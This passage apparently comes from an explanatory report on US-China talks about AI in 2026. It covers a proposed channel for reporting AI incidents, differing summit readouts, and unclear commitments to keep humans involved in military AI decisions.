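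Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed the AI exchange within consultations on trade and the economy, so the exchange was less separate than planned. The officials agreed to continue and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. R Street had objected to Bessent's role in May, arguing that the Treasury has no business setting technical norms for AI. A person involved on the Chinese side told 玉渊谭天 that the September talks had very little time and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November.

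Trump then hosted Xi in Washington. As the summit closed on September 25, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that it had produced no formal AI agreement. Late that night the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. The Chinese government published almost the same text the next day, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House used "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term, where the Chinese text used "AI," and said the next exchange would take place "by" November rather than "in" November.

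The two texts were closer to each other than the 2023 readouts were. But the shared wording covers both "risks and benefits," which gives Chinese officials an opening to bring up access to technology, a subject McGuire wanted to keep out. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

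The announcement did not settle how the channel would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it. On November 10 Bessent said the dialogue should also cover how to test advanced models before release. But a week later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* had warned of this problem, arguing that the presidents' approval produces "a channel rather than a process" unless government agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and follow up.

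Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, Ng (2026) described a warm meeting that left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. If so, they went well beyond the Lima sentence of 2024, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would also count against McGuire's prediction that the two governments would not give up the advantages of AI in any other military field.

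But Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, and then that it should not act alone in "major military actions." The first version would cover a drone that picks its own target, but the second might not, and it would restrict both armed forces much less. An oral summary by one side is also weaker evidence than the Lima sentence, whose wording both sides had agreed on.

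It is unclear whether officials held the separate November round. On November 24, Caixin ran Gilad Abiri's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) with a caption that still gave November as the date of the next dialogue. Abiri wanted the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they also have to deal with a trade truce that expires on January 10.
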